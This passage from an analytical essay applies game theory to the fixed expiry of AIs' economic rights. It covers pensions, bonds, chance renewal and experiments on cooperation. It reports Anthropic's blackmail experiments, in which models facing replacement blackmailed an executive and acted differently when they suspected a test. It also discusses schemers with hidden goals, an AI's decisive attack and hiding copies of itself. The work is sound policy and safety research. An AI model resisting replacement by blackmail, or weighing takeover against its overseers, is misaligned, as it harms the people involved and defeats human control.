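The likelihood of another round also had little effect on the models' cooperation. When the chance of continuing rose from 50 to 75 per cent, cooperation in the original human experiment rose from 27 to 38 per cent, but the models' average didn't rise. Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, defected at least 91 per cent of the time in every condition, even at 75 per cent, where cooperating with a reciprocating partner would have earned a higher payoff. Reasoning before answering therefore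 doesn't guarantee that a model will respond sensibly to a higher chance of future rounds.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, separates the type of ending from a model's position within the game. Four copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing a token helped the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Teo tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

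The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game's ending was random than when it was fixed. But it contributed its usual amount in the last round even when Teo announced that round. The only exception was at one setting for the randomness of the model's answers, and Teo treats it as noise. The smaller models contributed about the same under either ending. In human versions of this game, by contrast, contributions fall by almost a token a round.

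Teo concludes that the largest model recognised the kind of game and produced a matching response, without reasoning backward from the last round. That fits the data, though other explanations might too. Teo also suggests that backward induction may appear in larger models, citing the last-round defection that Affonso found. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 is a far more capable model and didn't defect more in the last round either.

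### Scoring models against a last round they never heard about

A model can react to a last round only if it knows when that round will come. Researchers can overlook this when they compare a model's play with the theory for a fixed number of rounds. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected this mistake in their earlier work.

In one study, seven models played a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. The first version of the paper judged their cooperation against backward induction from a known last round. But the prompts gave only the current round number, not the total. As far as the models knew, the game could have gone on indefinitely, and cooperation can be rational in such a game. The corrected version therefore no longer treats cooperation in round 15 as a departure from rational play.

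The first version had a second fault, which created a false endgame effect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited the length of the models' answers, and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded each empty answer as a defection, including 78 per cent of the moves by one model, Kimi K2. In the uncorrected data, cooperation appeared to fall to 76 per cent as the game went on. With the empty answers removed, it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round 15.

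Affonso's study avoids both problems, since the prompts gave the total number of rounds and the analysis left out answers the software couldn't read. But whether an AI defects in the last round may still depend on how the prompt is worded. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives in different ways in a separate bluffing game, GPT-4o Mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 to about 65 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59 per cent.

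### Models that learn they will be replaced

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how 16 models from several developers behaved when they faced being switched off and replaced, which is very different from losing a few points. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email at a fictional company. It read that an executive planned to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

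Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways of preventing the replacement, so these rates don't measure how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. Some models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test, it attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

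Unlike models with expiring economic rights, the models in Anthropic's test had no property, no contracts and nobody to bargain with. They had nothing to lose by resisting and no prospect of further trade if they held back. This setup resembles the game without rights that Salib and Goldstein think leads to conflict. It doesn't test their claim that rights would prevent conflict, because Anthropic didn't include a version in which the model had valuable rights to protect.

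The models also had only a few hours' notice, whereas a holder would have years to negotiate, lobby for renewal, wind up its business peacefully or plan an attack.

The tests are most comparable to the expiry of rights if the holder expects its maker to delete or retrain it once its rights lapse, because the last day of the grant would then also be a replacement deadline. They would be much weaker evidence of what the holder would do if it expected to keep running and lose only its right to trade. The lapse value could therefore matter more than the loss of the rights themselves.

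### What games for points leave out

A model in a text game has nothing at stake when the game ends, because it can't spend its points and nobody confiscates them. An AI with savings, staff and unfinished contracts would have much more to protect, and perhaps more to gain by defecting, so it might behave better than the models in these games or much worse.

Defection in these games is also mild, so we can't infer a model's willingness to attack from how it plays for points. A model that takes 5 points instead of 3 might still refuse to hurt anyone, and one that shares points fairly might still fight to avoid deletion. Claude Opus 4.6 defected about 7 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated. If every such defection were a decisive attack, a partner that always cooperated would have less than an even chance of surviving ten rounds, though this isn't a forecast.

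The games are also short. A model can finish ten rounds in minutes, with no opportunity to act between rounds. None of these tests measures whether a model would use a ten-year term to move its assets or copies of itself out of the grantor's reach.

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most familiar games in academic writing, so a model could recognise it from the payoffs alone, even with neutral labels for the choices, and repeat a strategy from its training data. That data would contain much less guidance on how to behave when a real legislature is about to end the model's rights.

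Payne and Alloui-Cros also told the models to maximise their total score, whereas an AI with economic rights might have goals that nobody had given it. Affonso planned versions with different cover stories and stated goals but didn't run them at scale.

In a better test, an AI agent would manage a real budget for months, trade with people and know from the start when it would lose whatever remained. Researchers could then see whether it delivered worse work, hid money or broke agreements as the date approached. But they could safely offer only amounts they could afford to lose, so they would still learn little about how an AI strong enough to launch a decisive attack would behave.

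## Can a fixed date be kept if the end is made less costly?

A legislature could keep the expiry date and change what follows it. In the last of the 10,000 trades, a side that trades honestly gets 3 plus its lapse value, which is its payoff from whatever follows expiry. A side that attacks an honest partner gets 5,000. Trading is therefore at least as good as attacking only if the lapse value is 4,997 or more. So far it has been 1,000, because war follows expiry and each side gets 1,000 from it.

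Preventing that war would help, but if the two sides left each other alone after the date, each would get only 3,000, which is 1,997 short. The condition applies to humans too, so the two lapse values must total at least 9,994, but peace without trade is worth only 6,000 to the two sides together. The difference has to come from wealth the two sides built up by trading, or from dealings that continue after the rights end.

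These payoffs measure how much each side gets of what it wants, so the resources needed to raise them depend on the AI's goals. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) discusses paying AIs to cooperate with their developers when those AIs secretly have goals of their own. Some of these AIs would need little to be satisfied. One might care about a cause such as animal welfare, and another might want paperclips but not as many as possible. To an AI like that, a secure share could be worth almost as much as controlling everything. But an AI that valued each extra unit of resources as highly as the one before would need to be offered nearly as much as it could win by conquest.

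The figure of 4,997 is also based on the assumption that attacking an honest partner always works. If a failed attack leaves the attacker with nothing, a lower chance of success reduces the lapse value needed.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Lapse value needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 47 |
| 20% | 997 |
| 50% | 2,497 |
| 80% | 3,997 |
| 100% | 4,997 |

Stastny and colleagues concentrate on AIs with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, for which modest payments could work. Lukas Finnveden argues in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that a company probably couldn't compensate an AI for giving up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world, and he doubts that any deal would help much with an AI that strong. AIs of moderate power fall in between, so a company might be able to afford a better ending for some of them but not others.

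### What could outlast the rights

The most direct way to raise the lapse value is to let the AI keep its savings. A statute could end the right to acquire property without taking away what the AI already owns. Suppose each side has saved 2,500 of the 30,000 it earned, and would keep this money in peace but lose it in any attack. Peace after expiry is then worth 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 to each side, compared with 5,000 for attacking a peaceful neighbour. Honest trade in the last round brings 5,503, so neither side would gain by attacking then either. Each side would need savings of at least 2,000 for this to work.

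Humans might have less at risk than this if they could switch off an AI without much damage to their own property. They would then need another reason to leave it alone, such as depending on it to maintain systems that nobody else understands.

An AI without property rights also needs someone to own its savings for it. Stastny and colleagues suggest a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. A developer would donate money to the foundation for a particular AI, and the AI and the trustees would decide together whether to buy computing time, support a cause or invest. Their proposal is for near-future AIs that, like today's, are not legal persons, but it would also suit an AI about to lose its rights. The AI could transfer its savings before the expiry date to a foundation, which would remain a legal person afterwards. Stastny and colleagues admit that binding the trustees might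 be hard because the law wasn't designed for such a beneficiary, so they also want developers to choose trustees who care about the job.

Existing contracts could outlast the rights as well. Under a run-off clause, nobody could sign a new contract with the AI after the date, but courts would enforce the old ones until both parties had performed. A bank could then make the AI a seven-year loan in the ninth year of a ten-year grant. Humans would keep receiving services, which would raise their lapse value too. The clause would need to limit the length of contracts, or people would sign fifty-year agreements just before the date. As the remaining contracts ran out, though, each side would have less to lose by attacking. A run-off therefore only postpones the danger unless something else of value remains at the end.

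### A good ending and a bad one

With savings at risk, peace and conflict are both self-sustaining after expiry. A side that expects peace gets 5,500 by keeping it and 5,000 by attacking, while a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Which outcome occurs can therefore depend on how the two sides behaved before expiry.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove a general result of this kind, called a *folk theorem*. Folk theorems show that repeating a game can support a very wide range of outcomes. In this one, if the game is long enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give the players average payoffs close to any that are possible in the stage game, provided each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. The most relevant condition is that the stage game has more than one equilibrium and each player does better in one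 than in another. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, examines a version for players who discount the future, which also requires them to be patient enough.

Suppose two sides make a series of trades that no court can enforce. In each trade, both sides get 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5. Both sides also expect peace after the date if nobody has ever cheated, and war if anybody has. A side that cheats in the last trade then gains 2 but loses 4,500, the difference between its payoffs from peace and war. The threat of war is credible because each side does best by fighting if it expects the other to fight. Since both sides will be honest in the last trade, the same threat deters cheating in the trade before it,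 and so on back to the first.

War would be an excessive response to a bad batch of vaccine, especially if the accusation might be wrong. The two endings need to differ by only slightly more than 2 to prevent a single act of cheating, so a small difference in how much computing time the AI has after expiry could be enough.

A decisive attack gives the attacker 5,000 and ends the game, so the attacker never faces the bad ending. Making that ending worse therefore doesn't deter such an attack, so the good ending itself must be worth at least 4,997 to prevent one.

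Even for ordinary cheating, the victim may not want to carry out the threat. If the AI cheats a month before expiry, both sides might do better to forgive it and go ahead with the good ending, and an AI that foresaw this would cheat. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate. As the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs approach either a single point or a stretch of the *efficient frontier*, where neither player can gain unless the other loses.

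A punishment that moves the players along that frontier gives the victim no reason to forgive. For example, the grantor could tax an AI that had cheated, rather than end trade with it, so that the AI got 2 from each later trade and humans got 4. Over 1,000 trades the AI would lose 1,000, far more than it gained by cheating once, and humans would want to keep the tax.

### Renewal as the reward

Renewal could itself be the good ending that an honest AI earns. Suppose a term lasts for 1,000 trades that no court can enforce, and the legislature renews the rights if the AI hasn't been caught cheating. Without renewal there is no trade, and each side gets 1 from keeping what it has. Another honest term is worth 2 more per trade, or 2,000 in total. Cheating in the last trade of the current term gains the AI only 2, so it should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above one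 in a thousand. Humans have a similar reason to be honest if the AI would refuse to trade in the next term with people who had cheated it.

Suppose that during the first term the legislature announces that the third will be the last. In the final trade of the third term, neither side has anything to gain from a clean record, so both cheat. By backward induction they cheat throughout that term, and each gets 1 per trade, the same as it would have got without renewal. The prospect of a third term therefore gives neither side a reason to behave well in the second, and the same reasoning applies to the first. Each side gets 3,000 over the three terms instead of 9,000.

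Courts would limit the damage. If they can enforce half of the trades, the third and final term is still worth 1,000 more than no term, because those 500 trades bring 3 each instead of 1. The AI then has a reason to trade honestly through the end of the second term. It would cheat only in the third, and only in trades the courts couldn't enforce.

The announcement that the rights will not be renewed matters more if the AI can mount a decisive attack. Before the announcement, each side can expect trade to continue for as long as both behave. Afterwards, they are in a game with a known last round, and the danger may begin that day, years before the rights expire. A legislature that planned to stop renewing the rights would therefore have a reason to hide this, and an AI that understood that would wonder before every renewal whether it was the last.

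Conduct-based renewal also requires someone to judge the conduct. Legislators who were content to let the rights lapse could find fault with a good record. The reward would be more reliable if an independent auditor judged the conduct and the legislature had to follow the auditor's finding.

### Bonds and late pay

Employers have long had to deal with workers who are about to leave. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a way to keep police officers and other law enforcers from taking bribes. Each recruit would pay an entrance fee about as large as the possible gain from misconduct, earn the interest on it through a higher salary, and get it back as a pension after an honest career. An officer in the last week of service would then still have the whole pension to lose.

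Edward Lazear used a related idea in 1979 to explain mandatory retirement. A firm can discourage shirking by paying people less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. But older workers on high pay would want to stay longer than the firm could afford, so the arrangement includes a retirement date. Workers know this date in advance, and they work properly until then because misconduct would cost them the higher pay of their later years.

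An AI could similarly pay part of its earnings into an account that stays locked until some time after its rights expire. As before, suppose that cheating brings 5 if undetected and 2 if the court catches it. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, cheating brings 4.7 on average, or 1.7 more than honest trade. A bond of 17, which the AI loses if the court catches it, cancels this gain. With a 1 per cent chance of detection, the bond would have to be 197. To deter the AI from cheating in all of the last hundred trades at the 10 per cent rate, about 170 would be enough, because the court would almost certainly catch it at least once. These sums are small compared with the 30,000 that the AI earns over the term.

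Waiting before returning the bond could make detection more likely. Stastny and colleagues expect future researchers to have much better tools for working out what motivated an AI, so they would save the relevant records and judge its conduct later. If this raised the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent, the bond needed for one trade would fall from 17 to 1. Waiting wouldn't work with an AI that strongly preferred to have its resources now.

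A bond could also discourage the AI from moving money abroad. If the AI had savings of 7,500 and expected to lose half of them at expiry, it would save 3,750 by moving them, so the bond would have to be larger than 3,750. However, an AI that expected the grantor to take half its savings would hardly trust the same grantor to return a bond. An independent institution should therefore hold the bond, and forfeited bonds should go to someone other than the grantor, who would otherwise profit from ruling that the AI had broken the terms.

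A bond of this kind can't deter a decisive attack, because if the attack succeeded, nobody would be left to declare the bond forfeit. If the bond consisted of computers, the attacker could take them.

A pension can still give the AI a reason for restraint if only functioning human institutions could pay it. An attack that destroyed them would also destroy the pension, without any need for a court. Stastny and colleagues similarly describe a deal as giving the AI equity in a future where humans are in control. But the pension has to be large. If the AI's existence after expiry would otherwise be worth 1,000, the pension must be worth another 3,997, more than twenty times the bond that covers the last hundred trades.

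The payments would also have to continue after expiry, or wait until the AI was no longer a threat. An AI that received the whole pension on the day after expiry, in a form it could keep, would have nothing more to lose, and that day would become the new last round. Waiting might be realistic, since Stastny and colleagues expect more capable successors to make early AIs obsolete. Their proposal would keep most of the money in escrow until civilisation had become stable.

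### Would an AI believe the promise?

An AI that has lost its right to sue depends on humans to keep their promises. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will, the pension has to double from 3,997 to 7,994. If it puts the chance below about 13 per cent, even a pension equal to everything it earned would be too small. Stastny and colleagues agree that humans can make up for doubtful promises by offering more, but warn that implausibly generous offers may be less believable. A larger pension also gives humans more to gain by refusing to pay it.

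AIs have unusual reasons to doubt the offers they receive. Finnveden points out that developers control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, and routinely test it with invented situations. A model that reads about a generous retirement offer could reasonably suspect another test. He proposes that companies never deceive AIs about deals, and that they reserve a special string of text for messages that are always truthful. He also proposes that companies compensate AIs that are harmed by helping humans, especially if someone deceived those AIs.

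Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a sample company policy. Only designated staff could use the special text, and a compliance officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report. The draft is weaker on compensation. It states a broad intention to pay but makes no firm commitment because the details are not yet worked out.

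During a ten-year grant, an AI could check a promise much more easily than a model in a laboratory can, because it could hire lawyers, read the statute and ask its trading partners what the legislature was planning. After expiry, its owner might again control everything it saw, and could falsely tell it that the foundation had paid its pension. Forethought notes that no law prevents people from defrauding AI systems. The promise of a pension would therefore be more believable if a person or foundation with a right to sue also benefited from it, as heirs do from a will.

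Staggered expiry dates might help too. If some AIs lost their rights several years before others, the later ones could see whether humans had kept their promises to the first, which would give humans a reason to keep them. That reason would weaken with each group and disappear with the last, because no later group would see how humans treated it.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, without relying on long-term human commitments. This is good advice for ordinary trade near the expiry date, since an AI that is paid on delivery doesn't have to trust anyone for long. It works less well against a decisive attack, because prompt payment leaves the AI with less to lose afterwards. Later payments would do more to deter an attack, but the AI has more reason to doubt that it will receive them.

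In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic will interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it doesn't commit to acting on them. It made these commitments partly because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and it thinks a less troubling retirement could reduce this risk.

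The company went further when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter after it asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic doesn't promise the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the original commitments as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but wanted more practical ways to preserve access to old models.

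Models may well know about these promises. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, repeats the pledge to keep weights. Finnveden suggests that public commitments could be especially persuasive to AIs, because a company would struggle to fake years of discussion in the training data. Still, Anthropic could change its policy or go out of business, and a retired model couldn't sue.

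Keeping an AI's weights makes it possible to pay the AI later. But storage alone may add little to the lapse value, because a model that isn't running can't pursue its goals or spend its savings. If a stored AI had a 10 per cent chance of running again, and storage was worth nothing to it if it never did, revival would have to be worth 49,970 to bring the lapse value up to 4,997. That is more than the AI would earn from all 10,000 trades.

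Storage would be worth more to an AI that mainly wanted to avoid permanent deletion. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement and that newer ones are much less so. A peaceful retirement may therefore be becoming easier to offer, but Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. If so, their calm answers would be a poor guide to what they would accept.

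## Does renewal by chance keep cooperation going?

A better ending makes a known last round less dangerous, while chance renewal hides which round is last. Suppose a public draw after every trade decides whether the AI's rights continue, always with the same odds. However long they have traded, neither side knows which trade will be the last, so backward induction has no starting point.

The chance of continuing works like a discount factor. If the rights survive each draw with probability δ, the next trade is worth δ times as much as the present one, because it may never happen. Honest trade is therefore worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, the same as an endless series of trades would be to a party that values each trade at δ times the one before.

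Dal Bó and Fréchette state the folk theorem for games like this in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018). If δ is high enough, the theorem allows the same wide range of payoffs as Benoit and Krishna's theorem for games with a last round, and it also covers the prisoner's dilemma. But permanent conflict is still an equilibrium, as it is when the rights never expire.

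The greater the temptation to defect, the higher δ must be. On Kreps and colleagues' scale, where a lone defector gets 1 + *g*, the minimum is *g*/(1 + *g*). In the sale without contract law, *g* is 1, so the minimum is one half. The parties could therefore trade honestly without a court to enforce the deal, even if the rights had only an even chance of surviving each trade, but preventing a decisive attack requires a much higher chance of survival.

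### How small must the risk be?

Suppose that the rights lapse after each trade with probability *h*, and that the war game follows, which is worth 1,000 to each side. Counting the present trade, the two sides can expect 1/*h* trades on average. Honest trade is therefore worth 3/*h* + 1,000 to each of them, while attacking an honest partner brings 5,000. Trading is at least as good as attacking if

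3/*h* + 1,000 ≥ 5,000, which gives *h* ≤ 3/4,000 = 0.00075.

At one trade a day, the rights must then have at least a 76 per cent chance of surviving each year (0.99925 to the power of 365). This figure and the later calculations about AI rights are based on Salib and Goldstein's schematic payoffs, so the comparisons between designs are more informative than any single percentage.

At the highest acceptable risk, the rights last for 1,333 trades on average. With a fixed sunset, attacking a trusting partner becomes worthwhile once about that many trades remain, and each trade brings that point closer. If the risk is constant instead, the expected number of remaining trades never shrinks, so a side with no reason to attack today will have no more reason to attack later and faces no deadline for doing so.

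A party that also discounts later gains needs better odds to keep cooperating. If the discount is 5 per cent a year, the rights must have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving each year.

But the rights still end eventually, and in this model their end brings war. At the highest acceptable risk, there is a 24 per cent chance of war in the first year and only about a 6 per cent chance that trade lasts ten years. The draw removes the reason to attack early but does not improve what follows a lapse. A legislature that used it would still need to raise the lapse value, which would also let it accept a higher risk.

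| Lapse value | Highest risk per trade | Chance of surviving a year at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.075% | 76% |
| 3,000 | 0.15% | 58% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 4,500 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 4,997 | 100% | 0% |

In the bottom row, an attack would not be worthwhile even if the rights ended after the next trade, which is the condition for rights with a fixed expiry date to end peacefully.

The rights also have to end as soon as a draw fails to renew them. If the law allowed even one more trade, both sides would know it was the last. An immediate end would hurt anyone with a half-finished contract, and lenders would charge for that risk from the first day. With a 24 per cent chance each year of losing everything, a lender would need about 31.5 per cent interest just to break even. Credit would be very expensive throughout, though it wouldn't disappear as a date approached, as it would under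 a fixed sunset.

### Renewal on known dates

Few legislatures would want to hold a renewal draw every day. Suppose instead that the rights are secure for a year of 365 trades and then continue with probability *p*. The temptation to attack is greatest at the last trade before each draw, because only that trade is still secure and the whole year's risk of expiry comes right after it.

A full year of trade is worth 1,095 to each side, and if the chance of renewal is *p*, the average number of further years is *p*/(1 − *p*). In the last trade before a decision, trading honestly is therefore worth 3 + 1,095*p*/(1 − *p*) + 1,000. This reaches 5,000 only if *p* is at least 78.5 per cent. The same calculation works for longer terms.

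| When the rights can end | Chance of continuing needed each time | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| After any trade | 99.925% | 6% |
| Every year | 78.5% | 9% |
| Every five years | 42% | 18% |
| Every ten years | 27% | 27% |

If renewal is decided every five years, cooperation continues only if each renewal has at least a 42 per cent chance. If the rights instead face a constant daily risk of ending, they need only a 25 per cent chance of surviving the same five years. Concentrating the risk on one date makes cooperation harder to sustain because the day before that date is much more dangerous than an average day.

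The danger of an attack also grows over each term and falls after a renewal. If the chance of renewal every five years is 42 per cent, just enough to sustain cooperation, honest trade is worth about 10,470 just after a renewal, more than twice as much as an attack. That value falls by 3 with every trade until, just before the next decision, trading and attacking are worth the same.

If the chance of renewal were only 25 per cent, attacking would become the better choice with just under 725 trades left, almost two years before the decision. Both sides could foresee this, and cooperation would unravel back to the start of the term. If renewal is too unlikely, a decision date therefore has the same effect as a fixed sunset.

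A much smaller chance of renewal is enough to deter ordinary cheating. A side that cheats in the last trade before a yearly decision gains 2. If its partner then cheats in every later trade, it loses 2 on each of the 365 trades in any further year. A renewal chance of 0.3 per cent would therefore be enough to make honesty the better choice. If the AI is too weak to mount a decisive attack, almost any real prospect of renewal will keep cooperation going.

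### Endings that are merely unclear

A legislature might try to get the same benefit without a lottery by leaving the expiry date vague. The economist Larry Samuelson argued in 1987 that uncertainty about the length of a finite prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation rational. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proved that very little uncertainty is enough. For any stage game, if common knowledge of the number of rounds is slightly incomplete, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can come close to any outcome the folk theorem allows.

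Neyman's article describes how small the gap in knowledge can be. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and they almost always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, and so on for many layers, but not for all of them. For instance, if the chance of inexact knowledge were 1 per cent in a game of 10,000 rounds, there could be a hundred layers, while backward induction to the first round needs nearly 10,000.

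An experiment in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) created such a gap. One player received the true number of rounds and the other a number that was five too low, and neither knew which they had. If the true number is 25, the player who sees 25 thinks the game will last 25 or 30 rounds, and the player who sees 20 thinks it will last 20 or 25. Both know the game will end, and each knows the other knows this. Yet cooperating until the second-last round is an equilibrium, as is defecting throughout. In the experiment, many players did cooperate.

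When round 21 begins, the player who saw 20 can work out that round 25 is the last. The other player still thinks there may be 30 rounds. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the less informed player might suffer one bad round. But if the better informed player could launch a decisive attack, it could time the attack for when its partner still expected to go on trading.

A slightly vague date also does little to prevent a decisive attack. If an attack becomes worthwhile more than three years before the end, uncertainty about the exact week hardly matters. Even a very vague date can fail to prevent an attack. Suppose officials secretly choose a day between the fifth and fifteenth years, with every day equally likely. If the rights are still in force after about seven years and eight months, the two sides can expect fewer than 1,333 further trades, so attacking an honest partner becomes worthwhile.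 Both can foresee this from the start, so cooperation unravels as before.

A constant risk avoids the problem because the expected time left is the same however much time has passed. A maximum term would bring the problem back. If the rights had to end after fifty years regardless of the draws, the fiftieth year would contain a known last round.

### How people respond to a random ending

In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran the first laboratory test of a random ending. They varied the chance that a prisoner's dilemma would continue after each round, and people cooperated more when the game was likelier to continue. In 1983 they varied that chance again, with 12 versions of the game, and people cooperated most when the chance of continuing was at the middle value tested. Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled 15 experiments, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, and estimated how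 people would play a game with payoffs like those of 1978 as they gained experience.

| First-round cooperation | 10.5% chance of continuing | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, 1978 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Murnighan and Roth, 1983 | 18% | 37% | 29% |
| Pooled estimate, first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Pooled estimate, seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Pooled estimate, 15th game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

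The early studies had serious flaws. According to Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), their participants played against the experimenter rather than one another, and their pay wasn't proportional to their points. They also had little chance to learn, because they played only one game under each set of conditions.

Even a clear rise in cooperation would not have shown that the chance of another round caused it. A game that is more likely to continue also lasts longer on average, and people cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is last. Dal Bó therefore compared random endings with fixed endings of the same expected length. In his experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played for money, and no two of them played each other in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in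 front of everyone after each round to decide whether the game continued. The table leaves out the first three games under each rule, when people were still learning.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| 50% chance of continuing | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| 75% chance of continuing | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

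The random ending raised cooperation in the first round and raised it more later. In the fourth round, people who knew it was the last cooperated 11 per cent of the time, about the same as people who played only once (10 per cent). People with a 75 per cent chance of continuing cooperated more than three times as often. Overestimating the length of random games can't explain this, because in a separate test 93 per cent of people guessed the right length or a shorter one.

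Dal Bó also tested whether the theoretical minimum matters, using two similar sets of payoffs. In theory, sustaining cooperation required at least a 54 per cent chance of another round with the first set and 45 per cent with the second. When the actual chance was 50 per cent, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. So people do respond to the odds, but most pairs failed to cooperate even where the theory allowed it.

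However, Normann and Wallace (2012), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment*, found that the type of ending had no significant effect on how often people cooperated. They compared a known end, an unknown end, and random endings with a high and a low chance of continuing. Dal Bó and Fréchette think this result is not very informative, because each person played only one repeated game. Their own estimates support that explanation, since the chance of continuing matters much less in a first game than in a 15th.

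Experience may not explain every disagreement. Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe a 2015 study by Lugovskyy and colleagues, in which people contributed no more to a shared pot when the game ended at random than when it had a fixed last round. But contributions fell more steeply towards the end of the fixed games, so knowing the last round still had an effect.

These results are encouraging for the design, but the first game is the most relevant to a legislature that has never granted such rights. In the pooled estimates, raising the chance of continuing from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent increases cooperation by only about 14 percentage points in the first game, compared with 61 points in the 15th.

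Meeting the theoretical minimum also isn't enough to make cooperation common. By the seventh game, people cooperated in 49 per cent of first rounds where an equilibrium could sustain cooperation and in 14 per cent where it couldn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it remains worthwhile despite serious doubt about the partner. They measure how much doubt it can withstand by the trust needed to start cooperating, as Embrey and colleagues did for games with a known last round. For a decisive attack, the trust needed is 1,000/(3/*h* − 3,000).

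| Chance that the rights survive a year | Average life of the rights | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 3.7 years | 100% |
| 80% | 4.5 years | 52% |
| 90% | 9.5 years | 14% |
| 95% | 19.5 years | 5% |

If the chance of renewal were 76 per cent, a side would have to be certain that the other was peaceful before it cooperated. At 90 per cent, it would need to see only about a one in seven chance that the other was peaceful. A legislature that wanted chance renewal to keep the peace should therefore set the risk of non-renewal well below the theoretical maximum.

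More participants could make cooperation even harder. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell when groups were larger, even with the theoretical minimum held constant. Treating "humans" and "AIs" as two single players may therefore make cooperation look more likely than it is.

### A legislature is not a die

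Nobody in Dal Bó's sessions could influence the die, but a legislature decides for reasons. It may be more likely to end the rights after an accident, or when newer systems can do the same work more cheaply. Both sides can see such reasons emerging, and a capable AI might forecast the vote better than most legislators could.

If the AI can forecast votes well, cooperation needs a high enough chance of renewal before every vote, not just on average. Suppose that the legislature votes every five years and renews the rights 60 per cent of the time, well above the 42 per cent needed. Before half of the votes, the AI learns that renewal is certain. Before the other half, it learns that the chance is only 20 per cent. After that bad news, honest trade is worth at most about 3,740 to the AI just before the vote, while attacking an honest partner would bring it 5,000.

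A grantor that chooses when to end the rights could also secretly prepare to repeal them and shut the AI down on the same morning. The AI would then be like the player who sees 25 and still thinks the game may last 30 rounds. A leak would warn the AI, but a credible leak of the repeal date would also create a known last round. An AI that feared secret preparations might attack without waiting for a leak.

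A public draw could remove this advantage. Every day, the government and the AI could each choose a number from 0 to 3,999 and publish it in sealed electronic form. They would then open both numbers and add them. If dividing the total by 4,000 left a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, the rights would end at once. The chance of that is exactly 0.00075 as long as at least one side chooses at random, so neither could fix the result alone. The law would also need a rule for cases where one side saw the other's number and refused to open its own.

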